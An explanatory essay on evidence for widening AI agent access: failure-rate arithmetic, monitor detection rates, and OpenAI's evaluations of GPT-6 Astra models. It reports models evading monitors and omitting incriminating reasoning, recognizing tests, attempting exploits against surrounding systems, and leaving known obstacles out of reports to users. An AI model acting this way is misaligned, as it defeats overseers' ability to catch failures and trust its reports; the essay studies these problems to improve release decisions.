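Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a rare flaw that a small pilot misses can cause frequent harm after full release. Suppose a flaw causes serious harm in one task in 100,000. A pilot of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no such harm, but a full release handling 10 million tasks a day would produce about 100 serious failures daily. If the developer first opened the model to 1% of that traffic, it could expect about one failure a day, few enough to investigate before expanding the release.

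### Evidence for widening access

A clean record counts only if the monitoring would have caught a failure. If the monitoring detects each violation with probability *d*, the rule of three puts the highest violation rate compatible with *n* clean, independent tasks at about

3 / (*n* × *d*)

With 30,000 clean tasks and perfect monitoring, that is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half of violations, it is 1 in 5,000. Developers can estimate *d*, the share of violations the monitor catches, by planting some and counting how many it finds, though planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

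OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but the company acknowledges that this monitoring has become less dependable. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when researchers told it to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests, according to documentation thezvi quotes. More use therefore adds less assurance than it would if the monitors were dependable.

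The test tasks also have to come from the setting where the developer wants to release the agent. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence for giving Astra to more programmers, but little evidence about how an agent would handle hospital bills. A hospital could get better evidence by having the agent replay the hospital's own past tasks on simulated systems, where mistakes would harm nobody.

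OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems, when given the chance, instead of solving especially hard hacking tasks. When instructed to develop exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real work, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Evidence from monitored use on real tasks should therefore count for more than another perfect score on these tests.

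Developers should also set the required failure rate, and the result that would make them narrow access again, before they see the results. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its work poorly to users. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra while acknowledging that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than the shelved model, but Jain's reported remarks included no figure for the standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same one.
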